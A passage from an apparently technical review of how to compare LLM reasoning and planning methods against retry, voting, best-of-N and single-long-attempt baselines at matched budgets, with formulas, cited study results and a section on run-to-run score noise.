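Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts and three successes, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. In the two-attempt example, the estimator gives 0% when both attempts fail and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct 75%. The researcher calculates this for each problem and then averages over problems.

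Averaging *p* across problems and then applying the formula once gives the wrong answer, usually by a lot. If every problem has *p* = 0.3, five attempts solve 83% of them. If half the problems have *p* = 0.6 and the other half have *p* = 0, the average score for a single call is still 0.3, but five attempts solve 99% of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% overall.

Real benchmarks look more like the mixed case. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 128 competition maths problems on which Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The success rates measured on each problem imply that ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. A published single-call score is therefore not enough to work out what a retry baseline would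 have achieved.

### Self-consistency

Where no verdict is available, the standard baseline is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the procedure:

1. Use a prompt that asks the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample *k* responses independently at a temperature above 0.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
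4. Submit the most common answer.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" sampled 40 responses per problem, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 depending on the model, and chose the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% for a single response to 74.4%. Weighting responses by the probability the model assigned them scored 74.1% at best, so a plain count is enough. Before the test, the researcher still has to settle details such as how to break ties, what to do with unreadable responses, and whether "18" and "$18.00" are the same answer.

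A vote helps on some problems and hurts on others. Consider a question with two possible answers and five samples, each correct with probability *p*. The vote is correct if at least three samples are:

```
P(correct vote) = 10·p³·(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴·(1 − p) + p⁵
```

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct samples, and the numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which samples are correct. With *p* = 0.6, the terms add up to 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08, or about 0.68, so voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 68%. With *p* = 0.4, voting lowers it from 40% to 32%. Wang and colleagues show in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that, with more samples, the chance of a correct vote approaches 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when it is below.

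If a single call has a 0.6 chance of being correct on half of a benchmark's questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half, a five-way vote scores 50%, the same as a single call. Five tries with a perfect verifier would solve 96%. In Iyengar's analysis of the 128 maths problems, voting levelled off near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reached 98% as the number of samples grew. A method with a verifier can use that gap, so comparing it with a vote makes the method look better than it is.

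With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If it comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote over many samples will choose it.

### Why voting suits planning poorly

Correct plans for the same problem often differ. If two packages have to go on the same truck, one valid plan loads package A first and another loads package B first. A program that compares the plans as text counts them as different answers.

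Suppose a model writes a valid plan 60% of the time, split evenly among six different plans, so each appears 10% of the time. Another 20% of the time, it writes the same invalid plan, and its other mistakes are all different. With enough samples, the invalid plan wins the vote almost every time, even though a single call is right 60% of the time. In the block-stacking tests of Stechly and colleagues, a vote among 15 plans did almost no better than one call.

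Wang, Wei and colleagues noted that self-consistency applies only when the answer comes from a fixed set. Some planning benchmarks meet that condition. NATURAL PLAN's trip-planning and calendar tasks have one right answer each, and *ACPBench* (2024) uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about planning domains, so voting is a reasonable baseline on both.

For open-ended plans, the researcher can vote on something other than the text. A program can put actions that don't affect one another into a standard order before counting, which would merge the two ways of loading the truck. Another option, used in programming research, is to compare what the answers do. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs the candidate programs on generated inputs and counts two as agreeing if they behave alike, and *Semantic Voting* (2026) groups programs whose outputs match exactly. For plans, the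 researcher could run each one in a simulator and compare the resulting states. But a simulator that knows the actions' preconditions can usually check the goal too, in which case it is a verifier and the vote is unnecessary. Voting on outcomes makes most sense when the simulator can run a plan but the goal is too vague to check.

Another option is to vote on one action at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this for Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks between pegs, using 20 disks and just over a million moves. It samples the next move until one candidate is a set number of votes ahead. The shortest solution has only one correct move at each point, so correct votes agree. Block stacking often offers several good next moves, so the votes could split again. Step-by-step voting also requires someone to break the task into steps, which makes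 it closer to a new method than a simple baseline.

### Best-of-N with a scorer

A scorer gives each answer a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. It may be a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), another LLM acting as a judge, or the generating model's own log-probability. The baseline works as follows:

1. Work out the cost of generating and scoring one answer, and divide the budget by it to get *N*.
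2. Sample *N* answers independently from the same prompt.
3. Score each answer with the same scorer and scoring prompt that the method uses.
4. Submit the answer with the highest score.

Scoring can use a large part of the budget. In the running example, one attempt uses 4,500 tokens. A judge of the same size would read the problem and the answer, another 4,500 tokens, and might write 200 more. Each scored candidate then takes 9,200 tokens, so the budget of 54,000 covers five candidates instead of 12.

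The scorer largely determines how good this baseline is. Chen and colleagues took 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, an early code-writing model that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability raised this to 44.5%, and picking one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. A scorer can be good on one subject and poor on another. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several weaker scorers reached 86–93% on maths problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached about 43%, less than accepting or rejecting answers with a single call to an LLM judge.

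More samples can expose a scorer's weaknesses, because best-of-*N* submits only the highest-scoring answer. If the scorer gives its highest scores to confident, polished mistakes, mistakes like these will be submitted more often as *N* grows. The researcher should therefore check on development problems that accuracy is still rising at the chosen *N*.

### One longer attempt

A reasoning model can also use the whole budget in one call. The ordinary prompt in the example has 3,000 tokens, so a budget of 54,000 leaves 51,000 for thinking and the answer.

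1. Subtract the prompt from the budget, and reserve enough tokens for the final answer.
2. Ask for more thinking, either through the provider's effort setting or by controlling the text directly.
3. If the model reaches the limit, end its thinking and have it answer.
4. Record how many tokens it actually used, and plot the result at that number.

With an open model, the researcher can control reasoning length with budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes. If the model is about to stop thinking too early, the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker and adds the word "Wait". If the model runs too long, the software inserts the marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". With a closed model, the researcher can try the effort levels and use the one that comes closest to the budget. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) groups results by requested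 budget and plots them against average reasoning length, which is a sensible way to present them.

Forcing a model to continue can unnecessarily weaken this baseline. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, with 16,000 thinking tokens, several parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than one attempt prolonged with "Wait" prompts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found voting better than repeated revision, though on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions.

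Other tasks favour longer reasoning over voting. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a model on carrying out long sequences of steps and found that voting among short answers did much worse than letting the model think for the same number of tokens. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a model specially trained to work in one long chain of reasoning and summaries did significantly better that way than with a 16-way vote that used the same 256,000 tokens in total. Either baseline could be stronger on a new planning benchmark, so when the method gets no verdict on its answers, the researcher should run both and compare the method with the better one.

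### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far, retrying has relied on a sound verifier such as VAL. Software tests and LLM judges accept some wrong answers, so with these checks, extra attempts eventually stop helping.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability 0.2, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts the 20 correct answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 28 accepted answers are correct, or 71%. Retrying doesn't change that share, because each new attempt has the same chances as the last. Iyengar gives the general formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer after up to *N* attempts:

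```
S = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

Here *a* is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted (0.20 in the example), and *s* is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, correct or not (0.28). The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt is accepted, and *a*/*s* is the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier | 10% false acceptance |
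|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 71% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit in real code. They retried HumanEval problems until a program passed the original tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

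The limit is lower on hard problems. With the same verifier but a 2% chance of a correct answer, 100 attempts produce two correct acceptances and almost ten wrong ones, so only 17% of accepted answers are right. Long searches are concentrated on these problems because the easy ones are already finished. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise argues that in maths, an answer that first passes after many failures is more likely to be a false positive than one that passes early.

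Further attempts can be harmful when wrong programs may be accepted. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty to an accepted wrong program. With these penalties, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. If the benchmark has such penalties, the baseline's cap on attempts should reflect them.

"False positive rate" can mean either the share of wrong programs that pass the tests or the share of passing programs that are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar reports that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs pass, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. These findings can both be true. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time, 1,000 attempts would give 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones that pass, so about 3% of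 passing programs would be wrong. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts would give 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so about 12% of passing programs would be wrong.

Lu and colleagues later tested 37 LLMs as verifiers. They measured a verifier's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without it. Models improved their own answers least, and a verifier from a different model family helped most. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong maths answers. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine made almost no difference there, but added up to 4.8 points on GPQA.

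For a fair comparison, the method and the baseline should use the same imperfect verifier, and a more reliable check should be used to score the answers they submit. If the benchmark scores answers with the same flawed verifier, every false acceptance counts as a success. That favours whichever configuration has more chances to get a wrong answer accepted. Revision may have an extra advantage if the verifier's messages show the model how to pass without being right.

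### Common faults

A baseline may be weak only because nobody tuned it. If researchers try 20 prompts for their method and one for the baseline, the results reflect the difference in tuning as well as the difference in methods. Equal tuning means trying the same number of prompts and settings for each, on the same development problems.

The baseline has to be tuned with the same budget as the real test. Suppose prompt A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while prompt B has a 30% chance on every problem. With one call per problem, prompt A wins, 50% to 30%. With 12 tries and a sound verifier, prompt A still solves 50% but prompt B solves almost 99%, so a researcher who chose the prompt using single calls would have picked the worse one for this test.

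Temperature also needs tuning at the budget used in the test. For one of their small models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. At temperature 0, retries are often near-copies of the first attempt, so they rarely succeed if it failed. Differences in how servers group and process requests can still change the output, which is why the retry baseline of Kapoor and colleagues could work.

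Temperature 0 can lower even single-attempt accuracy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent ten times at each of two temperatures. It solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4% at 1.0. Another model in the study showed no significant difference, so no single temperature is safe for every model.

A more serious fault is using the answer key to decide when to stop or which answer to submit. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to having an oracle pick the best of *k* answers. Pass@k is a fair score for a retry baseline when a real verifier could have picked the same answer. VAL could have done this, but NATURAL PLAN's marking program couldn't because it needs the stored solution. A retry baseline on NATURAL PLAN therefore requires a separate checker that tests the trip against the flights, dates and meetings in the prompt.

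### Checklist

- Write down which ingredient the comparison is testing, and give the baseline everything else that the method gets.
- Use the same model version, tools and verifier for both, and report the number of checks.
- Count the tokens of scorers, judges and failed calls.
- Try equally many prompts and settings for each configuration, at the budget of the final test.
- Fix the rules for ties, unreadable answers and running out of budget before the test starts.
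- Make sure that nothing in the loop can read the answer key.
- If the verifier is imperfect, measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, and measure again whenever the model changes.
- Save every attempt with its verdict and token count, so that others can calculate the baseline at a different budget.

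## What studies found once budgets were matched

Few papers on reasoning methods matched budgets before 2024, when Wang and colleagues compared several popular methods with self-consistency. They allowed each method at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and used 100 questions from each of five datasets. The six-agent debate used 18 calls, Reflexion up to 19 (ten attempts and nine written reflections) and self-consistency 20. Self-consistency beat both methods on four datasets and roughly tied with them on the fifth, HotpotQA. With 100 questions per dataset and no confidence intervals, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but nearly all of them favored self-consistency.

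The exception was Tree of Thoughts on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. At matched budgets, the tree search beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4 but lost by a wide margin with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Voting is a weak baseline on this puzzle, though, because different expressions can be correct, which splits the vote. A few lines of code can check any answer, so the obvious alternative is to retry until one passes. Stechly and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on the same 100 puzzles. A vote among 15 answers solved 6%, and 25 retries solved 42%. The tree search solved 76% but cost about $1.60 per puzzle. At GPT-4's prices then, that would buy almost 60 attempts with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens each. The two studies therefore don't show whether tree search would beat retries that cost the same.

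### Error reports against plain retries

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains: Game of 24, block stacking (Blocksworld), the same task with misleading names for the actions and facts (Mystery Blocksworld), and colouring the points of a graph so that connected points have different colours. They gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
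|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| Vote among 15 | 42% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Up to 15 retries | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| Up to 25 retries | 72% | 14% | 44% | 42% |
| Feedback: "wrong" only | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| Feedback: first error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| Feedback: all errors | 83% | 6% | 34% | not run |

The last five rows all use a sound verifier. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback makes very little difference and that retries keep most of the gains. This fits three domains but not Blocksworld, where reporting the first error solved 27 more problems than a bare rejection and 15 more than 25 retries.

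The advantage disappears on Mystery Blocksworld, where first-error feedback solved 8% and 25 retries solved 14%. The verifier's reports there were just as accurate. But a typical one complains that the action "succumb" requires "pain" to be true of some object, and GPT-4 could apparently do little with that. (With so few problems solved, the six-point gap in favour of retries could easily be luck.)

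The retries also used fewer tokens per round. Each feedback prompt contained every earlier plan and the response to it, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. If the original prompt had 1,000 tokens and each failure added 300, fifteen rounds of feedback would use 46,500 input tokens, while 25 retries would use 25,000. But feedback often succeeded early on Blocksworld and stopped, and the paper doesn't give average spending, so it is unclear which method used more overall. More retries probably wouldn't have closed the gap quickly, because going from 15 to 25 solved only four more problems. The Blocksworld result is therefore fairly good evidence that specific error reports can beat repetition, although it comes from a single old model.

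### Mind Evolution against best-of-N

The strongest case against simple baselines is Mind Evolution, a search method by Lee and colleagues. A program scores each candidate plan and lists the constraints it breaks. The model then acts as a critic, interpreting the list, and as an author, rewriting the plan or combining several. The retry baseline, which the paper calls best-of-N, uses the same program and the same cap of 800 candidates. A third method, sequential revision, starts ten plans and revises each for up to 80 turns using the program's feedback.

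These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with calls, tokens and cost averaged per problem:

| Task | Method | Solved | Calls | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Best-of-N | 100 of 180 | 472 | 4.9M | $0.47 |
| | Sequential revision | 149 of 180 | 280 | 35.8M | $2.75 |
| | Mind Evolution | 172 of 180 | 174 | 3.3M | $0.29 |
| Trip planning | Best-of-N | 247 of 320 | 274 | 0.8M | $0.10 |
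| | Sequential revision | 238 of 320 | 391 | 42.0M | $3.23 |
| | Mind Evolution | 308 of 320 | 168 | 1.7M | $0.17 |
| Meeting planning | Best-of-N | 347 of 500 | 444 | 4.3M | $0.39 |
| | Sequential revision | 310 of 500 | 484 | 32.6M | $2.53 |
| | Mind Evolution | 425 of 500 | 406 | 5.8M | $0.52 |

On TravelPlanner, Mind Evolution solved 72 more problems than best-of-N with fewer calls, fewer tokens and less money, so extra compute can't explain the difference.

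TravelPlanner marks plans against common-sense rules that the prompt doesn't state, such as returning to the starting city. Mind Evolution could learn these rules from feedback, but best-of-N received none, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is why it did so badly. A baseline that retried with these rules in the prompt could have tested that explanation.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the trip and meeting problems, which state their constraints in the prompt. But Mind Evolution cost more on those problems, by about 70% on trips and a third on meetings. Best-of-N seems unlikely to have caught up on trips even with an equal budget. It left 73 trip problems unsolved, and if it made 800 attempts at each, those problems took up about two-thirds of all its calls. Matching Mind Evolution's average cost would allow up to roughly 1,600 attempts per problem. To tie, best-of-N would then have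 to solve 61 of the 73 problems after failing 800 times on each.

Mind Evolution also solved 95.2% of 1,000 separate TravelPlanner test problems, but the paper reports the baselines only on the smaller validation sets. For each task, someone had to write a program that could check a plan and describe its faults.

### Debates and other multi-agent systems

Debates usually have no such program. In the standard version, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with 23 open models, most of them small. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers in all, and the baseline was a vote among nine independent answers. Average accuracy on 100 questions per task was:

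| Task | One call | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate looks useful on every task except arithmetic when compared with a single call, but it ties with the vote on three tasks and loses to it on one. Using different models in a debate didn't help either. Across 80 mixed teams, debate scored about one point lower (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6 points) than a vote among nine answers from the same three models.

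Even this comparison gave debate an advantage, because it matched the number of answers rather than the number of tokens. The debates used 3.4 times as many total tokens as the votes, and nearly all of the extra tokens were input that the agents reread. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports a similar gap. With 12 calls each, a vote used 15,763 tokens per question, while two methods in which models read one another's answers used 31,594 and 33,622.

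A technical fault initially made debate look worse than it was. Some transcripts grew longer than the models' context windows (the maximum text a model can take in), and the software gave no warning. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points on average before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, and the two were about level afterwards.

Other researchers found that multi-agent methods performed better. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Llama 3.1 70B with its weights compressed to four bits. In one of the methods, mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer the question. Each copy in the next layer then reads all those answers and writes a new one, and after a few layers a single copy writes the final answer.

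A single call scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that compute, the best scores were 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. Debate was 1.3 points above self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents was 2.7 points above self-consistency.

There are three reasons for caution about those gains:

- Each score has a 95% interval of about three points either way, and the paper gives no interval for the differences between methods.
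- The gains compare the best configuration of each method. Debate and mixture-of-agents had many combinations of agents and rounds to choose from, while self-consistency varied only in the number of samples. The best of many noisy scores is more likely to be a lucky one.
- The budget was an estimate of running time. Models read text much faster than they write it, so this unit probably charges less for rereading than a count of total tokens would.

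The debate result is compatible with the ties Ferreira and colleagues found. Mixture-of-agents is a more serious challenge to self-consistency, because Wunderlich and colleagues found that it kept improving up to their largest budget, while self-consistency levelled off at around ten samples. They tested only models that don't do long reasoning before answering, so it isn't clear whether the advantage holds for current models.

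Tran and Kiela used a different baseline, a single call with the whole thinking budget. They tried it against five multi-agent designs on the question sets FRAMES and MuSiQue. Averaged over four models and both sets, accuracy was:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential agents | Specialised roles | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
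| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

According to the paper's title, single agents "outperform" multi-agent systems. The middle row fits that claim, but at 10,000 tokens three of the multi-agent designs score within a point of the single agent. The paper sets aside the 100-token results because the models produced no useful reasoning under either approach with so small a budget.

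Individual models also differed from the average. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent at every budget of 500 tokens or more. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. The single agent may have trailed partly because it stopped thinking too soon. When Tran and Kiela asked it to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%.

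They also give a theoretical argument for single agents. A message that one agent writes for another can't contain more information about the answer than the text it was based on, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the full text as with only the message. Real models aren't ideal readers, and a good summary can help them find what matters, so the argument doesn't settle which design works better in practice.

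### Models that review their own work

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the same kind of comparison as Wang and colleagues, but with smaller models and proper statistics. It tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of those methods on a 7-billion-parameter version. Each model answered 150 school maths questions from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500.

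Mirzaei built the baseline from a pool of 16 answers per question, repeatedly drawing smaller groups from the pool and taking a vote within each. This gave a curve of accuracy against output tokens. Mirzaei could then compare each method with voting at the number of output tokens that method had used.

No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method reliably lost after a correction for testing several methods on the same questions, but only two of those losses remained significant after a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons. Both were on MATH-500, one with the 7B model using forced Reflexion and the other with the 3B model picking the best of its own answers. Methods in which the model judged or rewrote its own answers scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

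Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times, had exactly the same accuracy as a single call at temperature 0 in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, while using roughly five or six times as many output tokens. The rewriting either rarely changed whether an answer was correct or made as many answers wrong as it corrected.

Another test held the compute almost perfectly constant. The model wrote eight answers and either picked the best one itself or left the choice to a vote:

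| Model | GSM8K: model picks | GSM8K: vote | MATH-500: model picks | MATH-500: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The vote's advantage is large for the two smaller models but too small to distinguish from chance for the 7B model. According to Mirzaei, the advantage shrank because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. When they disagreed and only one was right, it was still usually the vote.

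The study also shows that a method can appear to work without changing any answers. Reflexion tries again only if the model thinks its answer is wrong, and the 1.5B model approved its first answer to every question. Its Reflexion score was therefore that of a single call plus a self-check. To learn how reflection affected that model, Mirzaei had to test a forced version with no early stopping.

The MATH-500 tests limited each call to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. This hurt single-answer methods more than votes, since a vote needs only some of its answers to finish. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had answered, letting the 7B model pick went from 2.4 points below the matched-budget vote to 2.7 points above it. Those questions are easier, so this isn't clearly the better analysis, but the 7B result for this method depends on the limit.

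*The Sequential Edge*, a 2025 paper, reports the opposite of what Mirzaei found. Across five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, chains of answers, each building on the last, beat parallel self-consistency in 95.6% of configurations when both used the same number of tokens. The paper used leading open models of the time, while Mirzaei tested no model above 7B parameters. Small models may therefore be bad at building on their own earlier answers, though differences in prompts or benchmarks could also explain the conflict.

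### Coding agents against independent attempts

An agent that gets feedback from running its code can still solve fewer problems than repeated independent attempts on the same budget. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three ways of spending up to $2 on each of 216 Codeforces programming contest problems: repeatedly asking for a complete solution from scratch, running SWE-agent once, and splitting the money among three shorter SWE-agent runs. SWE-agent lets a model write, run and debug code in a terminal. Independent attempts solved the most problems at every budget, and also when the limit was 50 calls instead of $2.

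The independent attempts had an advantage, however. They succeeded if the Codeforces judge accepted any of their programs, so they could use up to 50 verdicts, while an agent run apparently got a verdict only on its final program. The result is relevant to someone who can submit as often as they like, but not to someone who is penalized for wrong submissions or has to choose one program. SWE-agent was also the only agent tested, and it was designed for large codebases, where a model has to find and edit the right files.

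Dong and Shigida derive a useful rule for choosing between retryable methods. If a method costs *c* dollars per try and solves a problem with probability *p*, the best choice for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

```
−ln(1 − p) / c
```

The rule follows from the pass@k formula, since a budget of *C* dollars pays for *C*/*c* independent attempts at *c* dollars each. Suppose a single attempt costs $0.05 and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs $0.50 and succeeds 80% of the time. The single attempt scores 7.1 and the agent run scores 3.2. Ten single attempts cost the same as one agent run, and at least one of the ten succeeds 97% of the time.

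Like pass@k, the rule applies to each problem separately, not to a benchmark's average success rate. If a single attempt has no chance of solving a problem, its value there is zero, and an agent with any chance of solving it is the better use of the budget.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the feedback explains much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues tested Mind Evolution on TravelPlanner with parts removed. Without the critic, the evaluator's written feedback and two smaller components, the evolutionary search solved 46.1% of tasks, less than the 55.6% that best-of-N solved by retrying. Adding some task-specific instructions and the critic, which has the model analyse its plans, raised this to 76.1%. Adding the written feedback, which tells the model what is wrong with its plans, raised it to 91.1%.

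Models often judge their own answers poorly. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to GSM8K questions, it approved 99% of the right ones but caught only 16% of the wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it caught only 3% of the wrong ones. With a perfect judge in place of GPT-4, Reflexion beat self-consistency by a large margin. Models can also reject correct answers, as in Stechly and colleagues' Mystery Blocksworld experiments, where GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans.

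Independence also matters, because attempts that influence one another tend to repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues found that the variety of answers in their debates fell with every round. That would explain why sequential revision solved fewer trip and meeting problems than best-of-N, despite receiving detailed feedback and costing at least six times as much. Mind Evolution avoids this by developing four separate groups of plans and only occasionally exchanging plans between them. On the hardest trip problems, merging the four groups into one reduced its solve rate from 87.5% to 77.4%.

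The strength of the baseline depends on the type of task. Repeated sampling works only if the model sometimes gets the whole answer right in one attempt, as it can with many contest programs. Lee and colleagues invented a task in which the model hides a coded message in a poem or story. Best-of-N solved 1 of 101 problems, while Mind Evolution solved 47 for less than twice the cost of Best-of-N. Messy input can favour multi-agent systems. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, sequential agents overtook the single agent.

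Methods improve at different rates as the budget grows. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed-model debates went from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two and then stayed flat through five, so longer debates mostly waste compute. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the budget is at most three times that of a single call, and mixture-of-agents above that. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that no strategy was best everywhere and that the choice depends on how the model was trained. A new planning method should therefore be compared with its baseline on the same model and at the budgets where people would use it, because earlier results for debate or revision may not carry over.

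## Why the same configuration scores differently on each run

The conclusions of several of the matched-budget comparisons depended on gaps of one to three points. Running a configuration a second time can change its score by that much, even with the same problems, prompt and settings.

### Run noise and problem noise

Luck enters a score in two ways. A model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, which is run noise. The benchmark may also happen to contain more easy problems than another sample from the same source would, which is problem noise. Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two. In this invented table, 1 means solved and 0 means failed:

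| Problem | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Only the results on problems B and C changed from run to run, so they account for all the variation in the score. Problems A and D differ greatly in difficulty, but each had the same result on every run.

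The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single result is the variance between problems plus the average variance within a problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the law to language model benchmarks. For results that are either 0 or 1, it becomes

```
Var(s) = Var(p) + E[p · (1 − p)]
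```

Here *s* is the result of one attempt at a randomly chosen problem, *p* is the model's chance of solving that problem, and E means the average over problems.

Half of the twelve results in the table are 1s, so every result is 0.5 away from the mean and the total variance is 0.25. The four solve rates have a variance of 0.139, which is the problem noise. The values of *p*(1 − *p*) are 0, 0.222, 0.222 and 0, and their average, 0.111, is the run noise. The two parts add up to 0.25. (Three runs understate run noise, because a problem that the model solved three times out of three may still fail sometimes. Multiplying the within-problem variance by 3/2 corrects for this.)

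Only the 0.111 matters for a claim about these four problems, while a claim about problems like them involves the whole 0.25.

Suppose a configuration solves 40 of 100 planning problems. It might have a 40% chance of solving each problem, in which case all the variance is run noise and scores on repeated runs would have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4.9 points. Or it might always solve the same 40 problems and fail the rest. Every run would then score exactly 40, but scores on fresh sets of 100 problems would still have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The score from a single run isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and getting the same score twice is little evidence of how the configuration would score on new problems.

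*cua-speedrun* (2026) provides an example of the second case. It ran a computer-use agent through the same 50 tasks five times. The agent fully solved 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, and never fully solved the other six. These results imply that the score's standard deviation is only about one percentage point between runs, but nearly five between different samples of 50 tasks.

### Twelve coding configurations, ten runs each

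Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (programs that carry out the model's commands and return the output) and two temperatures. Each of the twelve configurations went through the benchmark ten times, giving 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an attempt. The table gives the average solve rate and the standard deviation between runs:

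| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
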